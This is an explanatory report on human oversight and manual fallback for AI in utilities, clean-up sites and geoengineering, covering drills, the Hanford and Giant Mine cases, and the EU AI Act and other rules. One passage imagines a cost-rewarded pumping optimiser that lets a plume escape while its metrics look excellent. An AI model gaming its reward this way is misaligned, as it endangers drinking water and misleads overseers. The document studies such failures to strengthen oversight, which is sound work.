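American nuclear operators have one of the strictest systems. They must requalify at least every two years, through a programme that includes a written examination and an annual operating test. The programme covers manual tasks, such as controlling the water supply to the steam generators, which operators can practise in a simulator. To keep their licences active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming their duties.

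Airlines also keep some practice at flying by hand in daily work. In 2013, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, urged them to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload was low. American airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the kind of failure that most of the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator could not handle. But pilots can meet the separate requirement for three take-offs and landings every 90 days while using the autopilot for most of each flight.

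NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, certifies control-room operators for three years at a time, and they renew their certificates by taking continuing education that includes simulated work. NERC also requires major grid operators to have a backup for their control centre that can take over within two hours. They must test the backup every year by running on it for at least two hours, and record how long the changeover takes. Like the 72-hour proposal, the test requires staff to complete a timed changeover and then keep the service going. However, a backup control centre can use the same kind of software as the main one, so a successful test is weak evidence that staff could work without that software.

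Pipeline control rooms either operate equipment remotely or send people to operate it (Federal Register, 2009). The US rule for hazardous liquid pipelines, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires companies to test an "internal communication plan to provide adequate means for manual operation" at least once every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests.

This requirement tests communication. It sets no deadline for taking control and does not require anyone to turn a valve. A company only has to check that its control room could direct manual work, for example by reaching field staff by radio, so it could pass even if the valve had seized or the technician on the radio had never operated it.

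### How often should a crew practise?

Suppose a crew needs 15 minutes to reach safe manual control just after a drill, and 40 minutes after a year without practice. If the time grows exponentially, then after t months it is

T(t) = 15 × e^(kt)

Here k is the monthly growth rate, ln(40/15) / 12, or about 0.082. If the plant can tolerate at most 30 minutes, the crew reaches that limit when its time has doubled, which takes ln(2) / k, or about 8.5 months. With yearly drills, the crew would be too slow for about the last three and a half months before each drill.

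| Months between drills | Time to safe manual control just before the next drill |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 19 minutes |
| 6 | 24 minutes |
| 8.5 | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 40 minutes |
| 15 | 51 minutes |

These numbers are invented, and studies of skill decay do not give a rate for control rooms, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. If the time grew by the same number of minutes each month, the crew would reach the limit after 7.2 months instead of 8.5. If the drill were too short and brought the crew back only to 20 minutes, the crew would reach the limit after five months. A crew that always took a quarter longer than average would reach it in under six. A plant therefore gains more from running good drills and attending to its slowest crew than from knowing the exact shape of the curve.

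The interval applies to each crew separately. If a plant has five crews and holds one drill a year, each crew practises once every five years. Drilling every crew twice a year takes ten drills a year. A plant could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by timing some crews three months after their last drill and others after nine months.

### On the live plant or in a simulator?

A drill on the live plant can reveal that a handwheel is stuck, a panel has lost its buttons or a radio does not work inside the pump house. A simulator built from the plant's drawings would probably show all of these working. Hydro could have asked a crew to run each machine by hand for an hour to find out which ones nobody could run.

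Live drills can also cause the accident they are supposed to prepare for. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after an electricity failure. The reactor's design was dangerously flawed, but staff had also disabled some safety systems and carried on after the reactor became unstable. A live drill should keep the safety systems on, affect one pump or unit at a time, and have fixed conditions for stopping. At a waterworks, for example, the supervisor might end the drill if the reservoir fell below 2.5 metres.

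Simulators are better for faults that nobody should create deliberately, such as a burst main at peak demand. Crews can repeat these faults and make mistakes without risk to the public. A small water utility may not be able to afford a detailed simulator, but it could share one with its neighbours or practise on a simple model of its tanks and pumps. Staff can learn to diagnose faults on the simulator or model, and use short live drills to check that the equipment works and that they can operate it.

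Some drills should begin with the AI still running. The Mail & Guardian column suggests leaving it on and telling operators that they can no longer rely on its recommendations. In its alert on Ukraine, CISA recommends planning for a control system that actively works against safe operation. For example, an instructor could have a simulated AI lower the pressure a little every 15 minutes and see how long the crew takes to notice. If the instructor announces that the AI has failed, the crew gets no practice at recognising the problem.

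### How a company can pass on paper

Companies often rehearse emergencies in tabletop exercises, where someone reads out a scenario and managers say what they would do. These exercises are cheap and can settle who has authority to switch off the AI. But if a manager says "we go to manual" and the discussion moves on, nobody learns whether the night shift can run the system manually.

Hydro had detailed plans for a cyberattack and had practised responding to one. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority reports that the company was trained to mobilise quickly, though it had not imagined an attack on this scale. That preparation did not give Hydro's workers the skill to run machines they had never operated by hand.

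A paper plan can also leave out information people need. In February 2020, ransomware reached the control network of an American gas pipeline company and encrypted the screens its operators watched. The company never lost control of the pipeline but shut it down for about two days because operators could no longer monitor it, according to Hammer, a newsletter writer who summarises official reports on such attacks. A company that expects to operate by hand should therefore check what its staff could see without the usual screens or the AI.

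The timing of a drill can also make a company look better prepared than it is. A drill at ten on a Tuesday morning, with every engineer in the building, does not measure how quickly one technician can respond at three on a Sunday. If the company announces the drill a week ahead, the crew can reread the manual. Safety may require some warning on a live plant, but the company could tell staff only that a drill will happen that month, and start timing the response when it calls the technician at home.

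### Measuring readiness

A single pass or fail hides most of what a drill can reveal. The owner could record several measures, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to safe manual control | Time the crew from switching off the AI until the system has stayed within limits for an agreed period | The crew knew the drill was coming |
| Quality of manual control | Count broken limits and lost output | The drill took place on an easy day |
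| Recent practice | Share of each shift that has personally run the system by hand in the past six months | Some people attended but only watched |
| Endurance | Compare the staff hours needed for 72 hours with those available | The plan counts contractors whom other utilities would also call |
| Working equipment | Share of manual valves and local panels that staff have tested | Staff tested only those that were easy to reach |

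The owner should report the slowest crew's time as well as the average. If four crews take 15 minutes and the fifth takes 60, the average is 24 minutes, which meets a 30-minute limit, but the plant is unprepared whenever the fifth crew is on duty.

Even an unbroken run of successful drills can be weak evidence that crews will take control in time. Crews that fail on one occasion in ten would still pass ten drills in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A plant would need 29 successes in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5 percent. At ten drills a year, that would take almost three years, and by then some of the staff and equipment would have changed.

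A supervisor who records drill times can spot a decline before a crew fails. A crew whose time has risen from 12 to 29 minutes over a year would still pass a 30-minute test, but the supervisor would have good reason to schedule the next drill sooner.

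## What is different about environmental clean-up that lasts for decades?

At some clean-up sites, switching off the equipment causes the harm it was installed to prevent, so an override has to be a planned change in operation rather than a sudden stop. An AI's mistake at such a site may also take years to show up. Published accounts describe AI that helps plan clean-up work but none that runs it, so the best evidence comes from conventional sites.

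### How pumping holds a plume in place

When a solvent leaks into the ground, groundwater slowly carries it away in a long plume. A pump-and-treat system draws the polluted water up through wells and removes the contaminant. Pumping lowers the water level around each well, so nearby groundwater flows towards it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance *A Systematic Approach for Evaluation of Capture Zones* (2008) uses the term "capture zone" for the region whose water ends up in the wells. A plume that lies entirely inside this zone cannot spread.

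In uniform ground, the capture zone of a single well reaches a width, far upstream, of

w = Q / (K × b × i)

Q is the pumping rate, K measures how easily water moves through the ground, b is the thickness of the water-bearing layer, and i is the slope of the water table. If K is 10 metres a day, the layer is 20 metres thick and the water table drops 2 metres per kilometre, then 0.4 cubic metres a day flow through each metre of width. A well that pumps 80 cubic metres a day therefore captures a strip 200 metres wide. A plume 160 metres wide fits inside with 20 metres to spare on each side.

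If the pump stops, the plume starts moving again. The plume travels about 8 centimetres a day, or 29 metres a year, if water fills a quarter of the ground's volume. Stopping the pump for a week of repairs therefore does little harm, but a permanent shutdown could eventually send the contaminant into somebody's drinking water.

### How an optimiser could save money and lose the plume

Suppose the owner lets an AI set the pumping rate and rewards it for cutting costs as long as the plume appears contained. The AI cuts pumping by a quarter, to 60 cubic metres a day, and the electricity bill falls immediately. But the capture zone shrinks to 150 metres, so a 5-metre-wide strip of the plume flows past the well on each side.

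A monitoring well 60 metres downstream detects no contamination for about two years, or longer if the contaminant clings to the soil. If staff sample the well once a year, they may not find the contamination until the third year. Meanwhile the AI's results look excellent, and if it retrains on them, it may cut pumping again.

The AI's own readings could also mislead it. EPA warns that the water level inside a pumping well is usually lower than in the ground just outside, so anyone who relies on the level inside can overestimate the capture zone. Bacteria and mineral deposits clog wells over time, which can lower the level inside further, so containment could appear to improve as the well deteriorates. EPA recommends installing a piezometer, a narrow tube for measuring the water level, near each pumping well.

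People have made similar mistakes without AI. A 2002 study cited by EPA looked at 20 American sites. At least 14 had no clear definition of the zone they needed to capture, and about half had never tried to work out from water levels the zone they were actually capturing. EPA seminar slides (2008) list other common errors, such as pumping less than the design rate without updating the model. An owner who has not defined the zone to capture cannot set a containment limit for an optimiser.

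Several measurements would reveal the mistake in this example, at very different speeds.

| Measurement | What it would show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flow meter at the pump | Pumping has fallen by a quarter | The same day |
| Pairs of piezometers across the edge of the zone | Water at the edge no longer flows inward | Probably within weeks |
| Sentinel wells between the plume and the people it threatens | The contaminant has escaped | After about two years |

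ITRC's *Pump and Treat Performance Evaluation*, guidance from a US council on clean-up technology and regulation, treats contaminant trends at sentinel wells as more straightforward evidence than maps of water levels. But by the time a sentinel well shows contamination, the plume has already moved. EPA advises using several kinds of evidence because a single kind is rarely conclusive. At a site with several pumping wells, inward flow is hardest to achieve halfway between them, so a pair of piezometers is well placed there. The people who take these readings should not depend on the AI to get them, and the AI's owner should not reward it for making the readings look good.

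### Planning decades ahead at Hanford

Researchers are already using AI to plan pumping at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State. Its largest pump-and-treat system started in 2012 and had treated 14.3 billion gallons of water by the end of fiscal year 2025 (Neshem, 2025, *200 West Pump and Treat Operations and RPO*). *Computational Tools for Supporting Pump-and-Treat Optimization at the Hanford Site* (Song, Demirkanli and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool called OPTIMA. An evolutionary algorithm proposes where to put wells and how much to pump, and a neural network predicts how the contaminant plumes would respond. The network takes 0.6 seconds per step, compared with three to five minutes for the full simulation on eight processor cores.

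In one test, the goal was to match the 95th-percentile concentration of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, that the existing well network would reach in 2038. OPTIMA found a plan with seven new wells that did this with two fewer years of pumping, and a plan with 17 new wells and about a third more treatment capacity that saved six years. However, that concentration could stay the same while one edge of the plume moved. OPTIMA can also minimise a plume's area (Song, 2025), which is closer to containment.

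The neural network's typical error for carbon tetrachloride grew from 0.28 to 1.61 micrograms per litre over a 12-year prediction. The final error is almost half the clean-up level of 3.4 micrograms per litre, so the predicted edge of the plume could be far from the real one. *A multiple surrogate simulation-optimization framework for designing pump-and-treat systems* tested five kinds of fast model on 200 cases and found that the most accurate kind varied from case to case.

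A more accurate network would not help if scientists had misunderstood the site. Carbon tetrachloride at Hanford has a half-life of about 630 years, longer than scientists estimated when they chose the clean-up method. At that rate, only about 5 percent breaks down naturally in 50 years. At the Saco Defense site in Maine, a 2018 model left out contaminant that had soaked into dense ground and was slowly leaking back out. Engineers designed an extra treatment based on the model's results. ITRC reports that a 2020 version included the leakage and indicated that the treatment would raise costs without significantly reducing risk or clean-up time.

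### Care that outlasts the people who planned it

Giant Mine, a former gold mine beside Yellowknife in northern Canada, will need care for generations. Roasting the ore left 237,000 tonnes of arsenic trioxide, a highly toxic dust that dissolves in water. The mine's operators stored the dust in underground chambers. Scientists and government agencies of the time considered this a suitable long-term solution, according to the Giant Mine Remediation Project (2016). The Canadian government took over the site after the mine closed.

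Before the main clean-up began, the Canadian Mining Journal reported that crews had to pump water out of the mine constantly, and that basic care cost about $15 million a year. The long-term plan is to freeze the chambers and the surrounding rock to −5°C or colder. CIRNAC's *The Remediation Project's Frozen Block Method*, a page from the responsible government department, explains that this relies on thermosyphons, tall metal tubes containing carbon dioxide, which carries heat from the ground up to the cold air without a pump.

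This is an unusually good fallback because the cooling needs neither software nor an operator. *Canada's biggest cleanup* (2014) reports that the rock would stay frozen for "many years" even if the cooling failed completely. That leaves ample time for repairs if somebody notices the failure. But if an AI monitors the temperatures and replaces missing readings with its own predictions, the screen could show frozen rock around a chamber where the last working sensor failed two years ago. Staff therefore need to see which values are predictions.

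Freezing the dust may be only a temporary solution. The Giant Mine Oversight Board's *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) describes the search for a permanent one, which would have to be safe at a very large scale and close to three communities. People may one day have to dig up the dust that workers are freezing now, and they will need to know exactly where it is. *Canada's biggest cleanup* describes chambers with many entrances and odd shapes that only mining engineers can interpret.

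Knowledge can disappear even if each generation of staff is careful. If contractors change every five years, a century of care involves 19 handovers. If each loses 5 percent of what the previous team knew, only 38 percent remains at the end. A successor would need at least:

- maps of the chambers, tunnels and seals, with an explanation from someone who understands them
- the original sensor readings, with each sensor's position and repair history
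- the reasons for past decisions, including why earlier teams rejected other methods
- the AI's goals and limits, and a record of every change it made
- the conditions that require action, and the people responsible for taking it

Staff should keep these records in forms that people can still read after the AI's vendor goes out of business. They also need to practise manual tasks, such as repairing a thermosyphon and taking a groundwater sample. A new team could survey part of the site by hand each year and compare its findings with the AI's account.

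A 2015 agreement between governments, Indigenous organisations, the city and a local public-interest group requires a plan for this care. The plan is still in development and will cover how people maintain, monitor and communicate about the site, according to the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Perpetual Care Plan* page. Other sites may have fewer parties watching over them.

### Cooling the planet

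Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying tiny reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Nobody has deployed it at scale. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* that reflecting about 1 percent of sunlight would offset the warming from greenhouse gases added since 1850. They work for Stardust, a company developing the technology, so they have an interest in making it look controllable. The particles would not remove the greenhouse gases, so the warming would return if injection stopped.

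A rapid return of that warming is called termination shock. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that it requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and an interruption that lasts many months or longer. About half the eventual temperature response to a sudden change appears within ten years. If injection had been offsetting 2°C of warming, roughly 1°C could return in a decade, five times the 0.2°C they use as a limit. A programme that cooled the planet by only a few tenths of a degree could stop suddenly without a serious shock.

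There would also be some time to restart injection, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere gradually. The fraction left after t years is about e^(−t), which is 92 percent after a month and half after a little over eight months. Parker and Irvine suggest keeping spare aircraft and spreading the work across several countries, so that others could take over if one failed. They acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. A software fault could do the same if every country used the same AI to control its aircraft, and spare aircraft would not help unless they could fly without that AI.

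In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that this optimism is excessive, because dispersed equipment and reliable backups would require states and companies to trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. A country with its own backup might sabotage the shared system to take control of the climate. Governments have also failed to take affordable action on climate change, so they might not restart the system even though the cost would be low. McKinnon therefore wants planning to start from the worst cases.

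Parker and Irvine make a good case that a restart would be physically possible for months after a stop, but McKinnon questions whether governments would use that time. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, assumes that injection never resumes after a stop. In the model, the damage from stopping grows faster than the hidden "ecological debt", so a programme that runs smoothly for longer can become more dangerous to stop.

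### An AI that chooses the injections

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed letting an AI learn where to inject aerosols, but did not present a trained controller. Every simulated year, the AI would choose one of ten amounts for each of 73 bands of latitude, which gives 10^73 possible combinations each time. It would practise on a neural network that imitates a climate model, because the climate model takes about 15 hours to simulate one year. The researchers would then check the AI's strategy in the full model and perhaps others.

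They suggest a simple score for each year:

score = −max(α_P × |ΔP| + α_T × |ΔT|)

ΔP and ΔT are the changes in a place's rainfall and temperature from pre-industrial averages. The weights α_P and α_T set how much each matters, and "max" picks the worst-affected place on Earth. This stops the AI from sacrificing one region to improve the average, but somebody has to decide how many millimetres of rain count as much as one degree. With 7,008 places on the model's grid, the worst score in a given year could also reflect chance variation in the weather more than a bad injection.

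Each practice run lasts only ten years, but phasing out 1°C of cooling would take 50 years at Parker and Irvine's limit of 0.2°C per decade. An AI trained only on ten-year runs would have little reason to avoid a commitment that becomes hard to end in year 30.

A later experiment shows how much the choice of goal matters. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) used a different optimisation method to cool a simulated ocean in five bands. When the goal was to restore the average land temperature, the optimiser removed 93 percent of the warming but dried the tropics. When the goal was to restore the pattern of land temperatures, it removed 92 percent and kept rainfall close to normal. Anyone who looked only at average temperature would have preferred the plan that dried the tropics. The best cooling pattern also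 differed between climate models.

*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) argues for conventional feedback control, which could work with three numbers describing the temperature pattern from pole to pole. People could inspect such a controller more easily than a network that sets 73 injection rates. The controller would still have to wait for the climate to respond, and people would still have to choose its targets.

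### What an override could mean

Suppose a country has three dry years after an AI changes the injection pattern, and its government demands a halt. The change might have caused the drought, or it might be ordinary bad weather. If the country's annual rainfall normally varies by 15 percent and the new pattern has cut the average by 5 percent, the average over n years is uncertain by about 15/√n percent. The cut would take 36 years to reach twice that uncertainty, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A 15 percent cut would reach the threshold in four years.

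Waxman and colleagues therefore propose monitoring how much sunlight the particles reflect, which instruments could measure monthly. This would show whether the AI had produced the intended cooling pattern, but not whether that pattern had caused the drought. Climate scientists who do not work for the operator would have to investigate that, using several models.

In the meantime, people could take the choice of pattern away from the AI and return to an earlier one that independent scientists had checked, keeping the total cooling the same. If governments then decided to end the programme, they could reduce the cooling by 0.02°C a year. Waxman and colleagues want a system that can phase down over "years to a decade". A decade is long enough to phase out 0.2°C of cooling at that rate, but phasing out 1°C in a decade would be five times faster than Parker and Irvine's limit. With a slow phase-out,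 however, a country that really was suffering from the injections would have to put up with them for longer. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that poor countries might be unable to force an end to them at all.

The polluted aquifer needs the same kind of override on a smaller scale. If operators suspect that the AI has cut pumping too far, they should return to the last rate that independent measurements showed was containing the plume. This stops more of the plume from escaping, but in the example the well cannot pull back water that is already more than about 32 metres downstream, so they might need a new well there.

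Owners can also limit how quickly such a mistake develops. They could allow the AI to cut pumping by at most 5 percent at a time, and require a person to check the piezometers before approving the next cut. Each approval should include a prediction, such as "if this cut was too large, solvent should reach the sentinel well by spring 2029". The engineer who approved the cut may have left by then, but a successor who finds solvent in the well will know which decision to reverse.

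## What do laws and regulators require?

From December 2027, European law will require that trained staff oversee some of the AI used in power, gas, heating and water supply, and that people can override and stop it. Neither this law nor the newer measures in American states requires a utility to show that it could keep its service running with the AI off. A few older rules for grids and pipelines come closer to requiring this, although regulators wrote them to address other kinds of failure.

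A rule on human oversight can require a stop button, a trained person or proof that the service works without the AI. An inspector can check the first two within an afternoon by finding the button and reading training certificates. The third requires a live test. For a town's water supply, someone has to switch off the AI and time how long the staff take to take over.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

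The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias
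- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The full text adds that these measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

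Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The vendor provides the override control, but the utility must assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but not to be on site, so an unstaffed pumping station could comply if an operator elsewhere can take control.

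Article 14 comes closest to requiring a fallback in the phrase "safe state." The phrase describes how the AI system must stop, but an AI that chooses setpoints can stop safely while the pump keeps running at a pressure that drains the reservoir. A court could read the phrase more broadly, because the stated aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health and safety, which a town without water would face. Even on that reading, Article 14 sets no deadline for restoring control and requires no drills.

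The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 has no such rule for an AI that recommends cutting off part of a city's electricity, where waiting for a second person to confirm could itself cause harm.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if people cannot oversee AI agents effectively just by reacting to them, Article 14 also requires providers to design for oversight before the agents act. This reading fits fast grid processes, where limits that people set beforehand are more useful than a stop button.

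### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and clean-up sites are not on this list. An AI-controlled distillation column in Europe, like the one in Japan, would therefore not be high-risk just because it runs a chemical plant, but it could be under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

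The legal requirements for AI in a waterworks or a grid depend mostly on the definition of "safety component." Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

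The exception would cover an AI that lowers pump pressure to save electricity if a bad setpoint could leave a hospital without water, even though its efficiency purpose would otherwise seem to exempt it. The vendor determines the intended purpose, but describing the product as an energy saver does not exempt it from the second test. An AI that controls chlorine doses would probably qualify more easily, because both too little and too much chlorine can harm people.

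The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of systems on each side of the line.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant and only report what they detect |
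| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage; detecting anomalies for an operator to check |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Data centres | Controlling a fire alarm | Predicting the load on a network |

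The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the entry "a narrow gateway". Most of the AI that grid operators are known to use gives forecasts and advice, and much of this AI would fall outside the entry.

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile because they could describe the same software in the same control room. Detecting anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when an operator checks the anomalies to make better decisions.

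The Commission exempts outage warnings partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missing warning can allow one, as it did in Ohio in 2003. The exemption also relies on the operator's judgement, while Article 14 warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly with AI that gives people recommendations. The Commission also exempts forecasts of grid imbalances because their link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the electricity supply.

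Some examples are exempt because the service can run without the AI or because separate safety systems stay in place. This gives vendors and utilities a good reason to keep a fallback. But a traffic department could install an exempt AI and, ten years later, have nobody left who can set the signals without it. The AI would then be essential even though its software hadn't changed. None of the examples includes a test of whether the fallback still works.

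These examples may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Another exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Providers must document their assessment of that risk before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

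### When the European duties start

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It sets these dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure |
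| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not set up on time. Without the postponement, companies would have had to meet the duties before they had standards to work from.

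Many older systems will be exempt from the duties. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the duties began to apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The cut-off applies to each model rather than each copy, so a vendor could install a pump controller at one waterworks in November 2027 and sell the same design to others in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption, which could matter for city-run waterworks. It is less clear whether an AI that retrains every night on new data has significantly changed its design.

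A weaker duty, covering staff AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that provides or uses AI. The Act originally required these providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A utility could comply by giving staff a short course on how AI works, even if nobody who takes it can run the pumps by hand.

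*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether humans can really take over from the AI. For example, a utility could withhold payment until its own staff have switched off the AI and held the pressure steady for a day. If something goes wrong, the utility may struggle to prove in court that the AI was at fault. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have adapted court procedure to address this problem, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

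### Advice from nine security agencies

CISA and its partners published joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The guidance deals with fallback more directly than the AI Act does. It was written by nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its disclaimer states that following it is voluntary.

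The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. To prevent this, they recommend training staff in how AI works and how to check its output, writing clear procedures, and asking for AI that explains its decisions. They do not specify how often a crew should run the plant by hand or how quickly it should be able to take over. They also list maintaining human training as a benefit of keeping people in the loop, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that involvement is enough to maintain skills.

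For active control, the agencies advise owners to "limit" AI without a human in the loop but do not ban it, which leaves owners a lot of discretion. The summary from the NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", so each owner must decide which decisions are critical. The agencies are firmer about keeping language models out of safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

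The agencies suggest no numerical thresholds for returning a plant to its non-AI controls, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and factories. They want existing safety and emergency procedures to include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and they warn that AI may not meet the safety standards such plants require. They add that current international AI standards are mostly aimed at office computing, so auditors have few standards for checking an AI in a control room.

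Utilities can write some of this advice into their vendor contracts. The agencies suggest requiring vendors to disclose the AI features in their equipment and to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. A large utility could probably insist on such terms, but a town with three technicians may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### American states

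On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that officials call it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file their first reports. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the order covers gas, water and electric utilities.

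The commission wants utilities to report what kinds of AI they have and how they use them, and it will use the answers to decide what rules the state needs. This inventory addresses a gap, since no survey shows how much infrastructure AI controls directly, but it will not make anyone better at taking control from an AI. The reports would be more useful if they separated AI that can operate equipment from AI that answers customers' questions, and gave the date staff last worked without each system.

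In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman made a similar request to the state's utility regulator in October 2026. They petitioned for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the rules for its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. They also asked about outside vendors and AI that helps maintain power plants. The petition requests an inquiry and creates no duty for utilities. If the regulator agrees, it will need to define levels of oversight carefully, because "human in the loop" has several meanings.

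Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, now in force, mainly restricts the government's power to limit people's use of computers. The original bill would also have required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure. The enacted law instead requires deployers of such AI to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework such as NIST's. They can write this policy after the AI is running, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A careful policy might include a stop button and regular drills, but the law does not require either.

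### The North American grid

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are binding cybersecurity rules for the computers that monitor and control the grid. A commentator on Energy Central points out that NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, and that they neither permit nor forbid AI. The commentator also describes grid security specialists discussing how, not whether, to expand the standards to allow AI on these systems. Until the standards change, a utility that installs AI on a covered computer would presumably have to protect it like any other software there.

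NERC's older rules on staff and backup facilities do more to keep humans in control, but a grid company could pass the yearly test of its backup control centre while running the same AI at both sites. Regulators could extend this test, or the yearly test of pipeline companies' communication plans, to cover AI by requiring companies to switch off their AI during the test.

### South Korea and other countries

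South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes certain systems in energy supply, drinking water production and nuclear facilities. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, keep records and have people supervise it. The government says it will wait at least a year before imposing fines. South Korea's AI duties for power and water apply almost two years before the EU's, but the statute describes human supervision much more generally than Article 14 of the EU AI Act does.

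According to Langer and colleagues, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some AI decisions, but their rules are less specific than the EU's.

The measures differ in what they demand.

| Measure | Binding? | Way to stop the AI | Trained people | Proof of service without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk infrastructure | From December 2027 | Required | Required | Not required |
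| Joint guidance of nine agencies | No | Recommended | Recommended | Fallback recommended, without a standard test |
| New York order | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required; reports only |
| Connecticut petition | No | Asks about oversight | Asks about oversight | Not requested |
| Montana law | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required; written policy only |
| NERC standards | Yes | No specific AI rule | Certified operators | Backup centre test, possibly with AI on |
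| South Korean law | Yes | Not specified | Human supervision | Not required |

### How could an inspector test oversight?

Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests, from a checklist to an experiment. An auditor using a checklist would ask whether the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Such an audit costs little, but a plant could pass all three checks even if nobody there would notice a draining reservoir. Longer checklists might add the skills a person needs or the maximum length of a monitoring shift, but there is no obvious point at which the list is complete.

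Langer and colleagues warn that if standards are vague, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company explains afterwards why it was the best option available. Oversight rules could then protect flawed systems, as Green warned. Vague standards also worry small companies, which cannot tell whether they have done enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet this duty. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and they say that requirement means nothing if nobody assesses whether the warning worked. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove what an overseer was aware of. No court has to accept their reading, and a vendor might argue that "enabled" requires only a warning.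 If courts did accept it, the reading would favour companies that test their operators over companies that only instruct them.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates the law into specific checks, such as confirming that a human operator can take control at any time while the AI is running. "At any time" makes this a demanding test, because an override that works once in quiet conditions may not work in others. At a pumping station, an inspector should try the override while pump starts are waiting in the queue, while the link to the control centre is down, and just after a software update.

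In a full experiment, researchers would count how many of the AI's errors overseers caught while monitoring it for a set period. They would also have to count needless overrides, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

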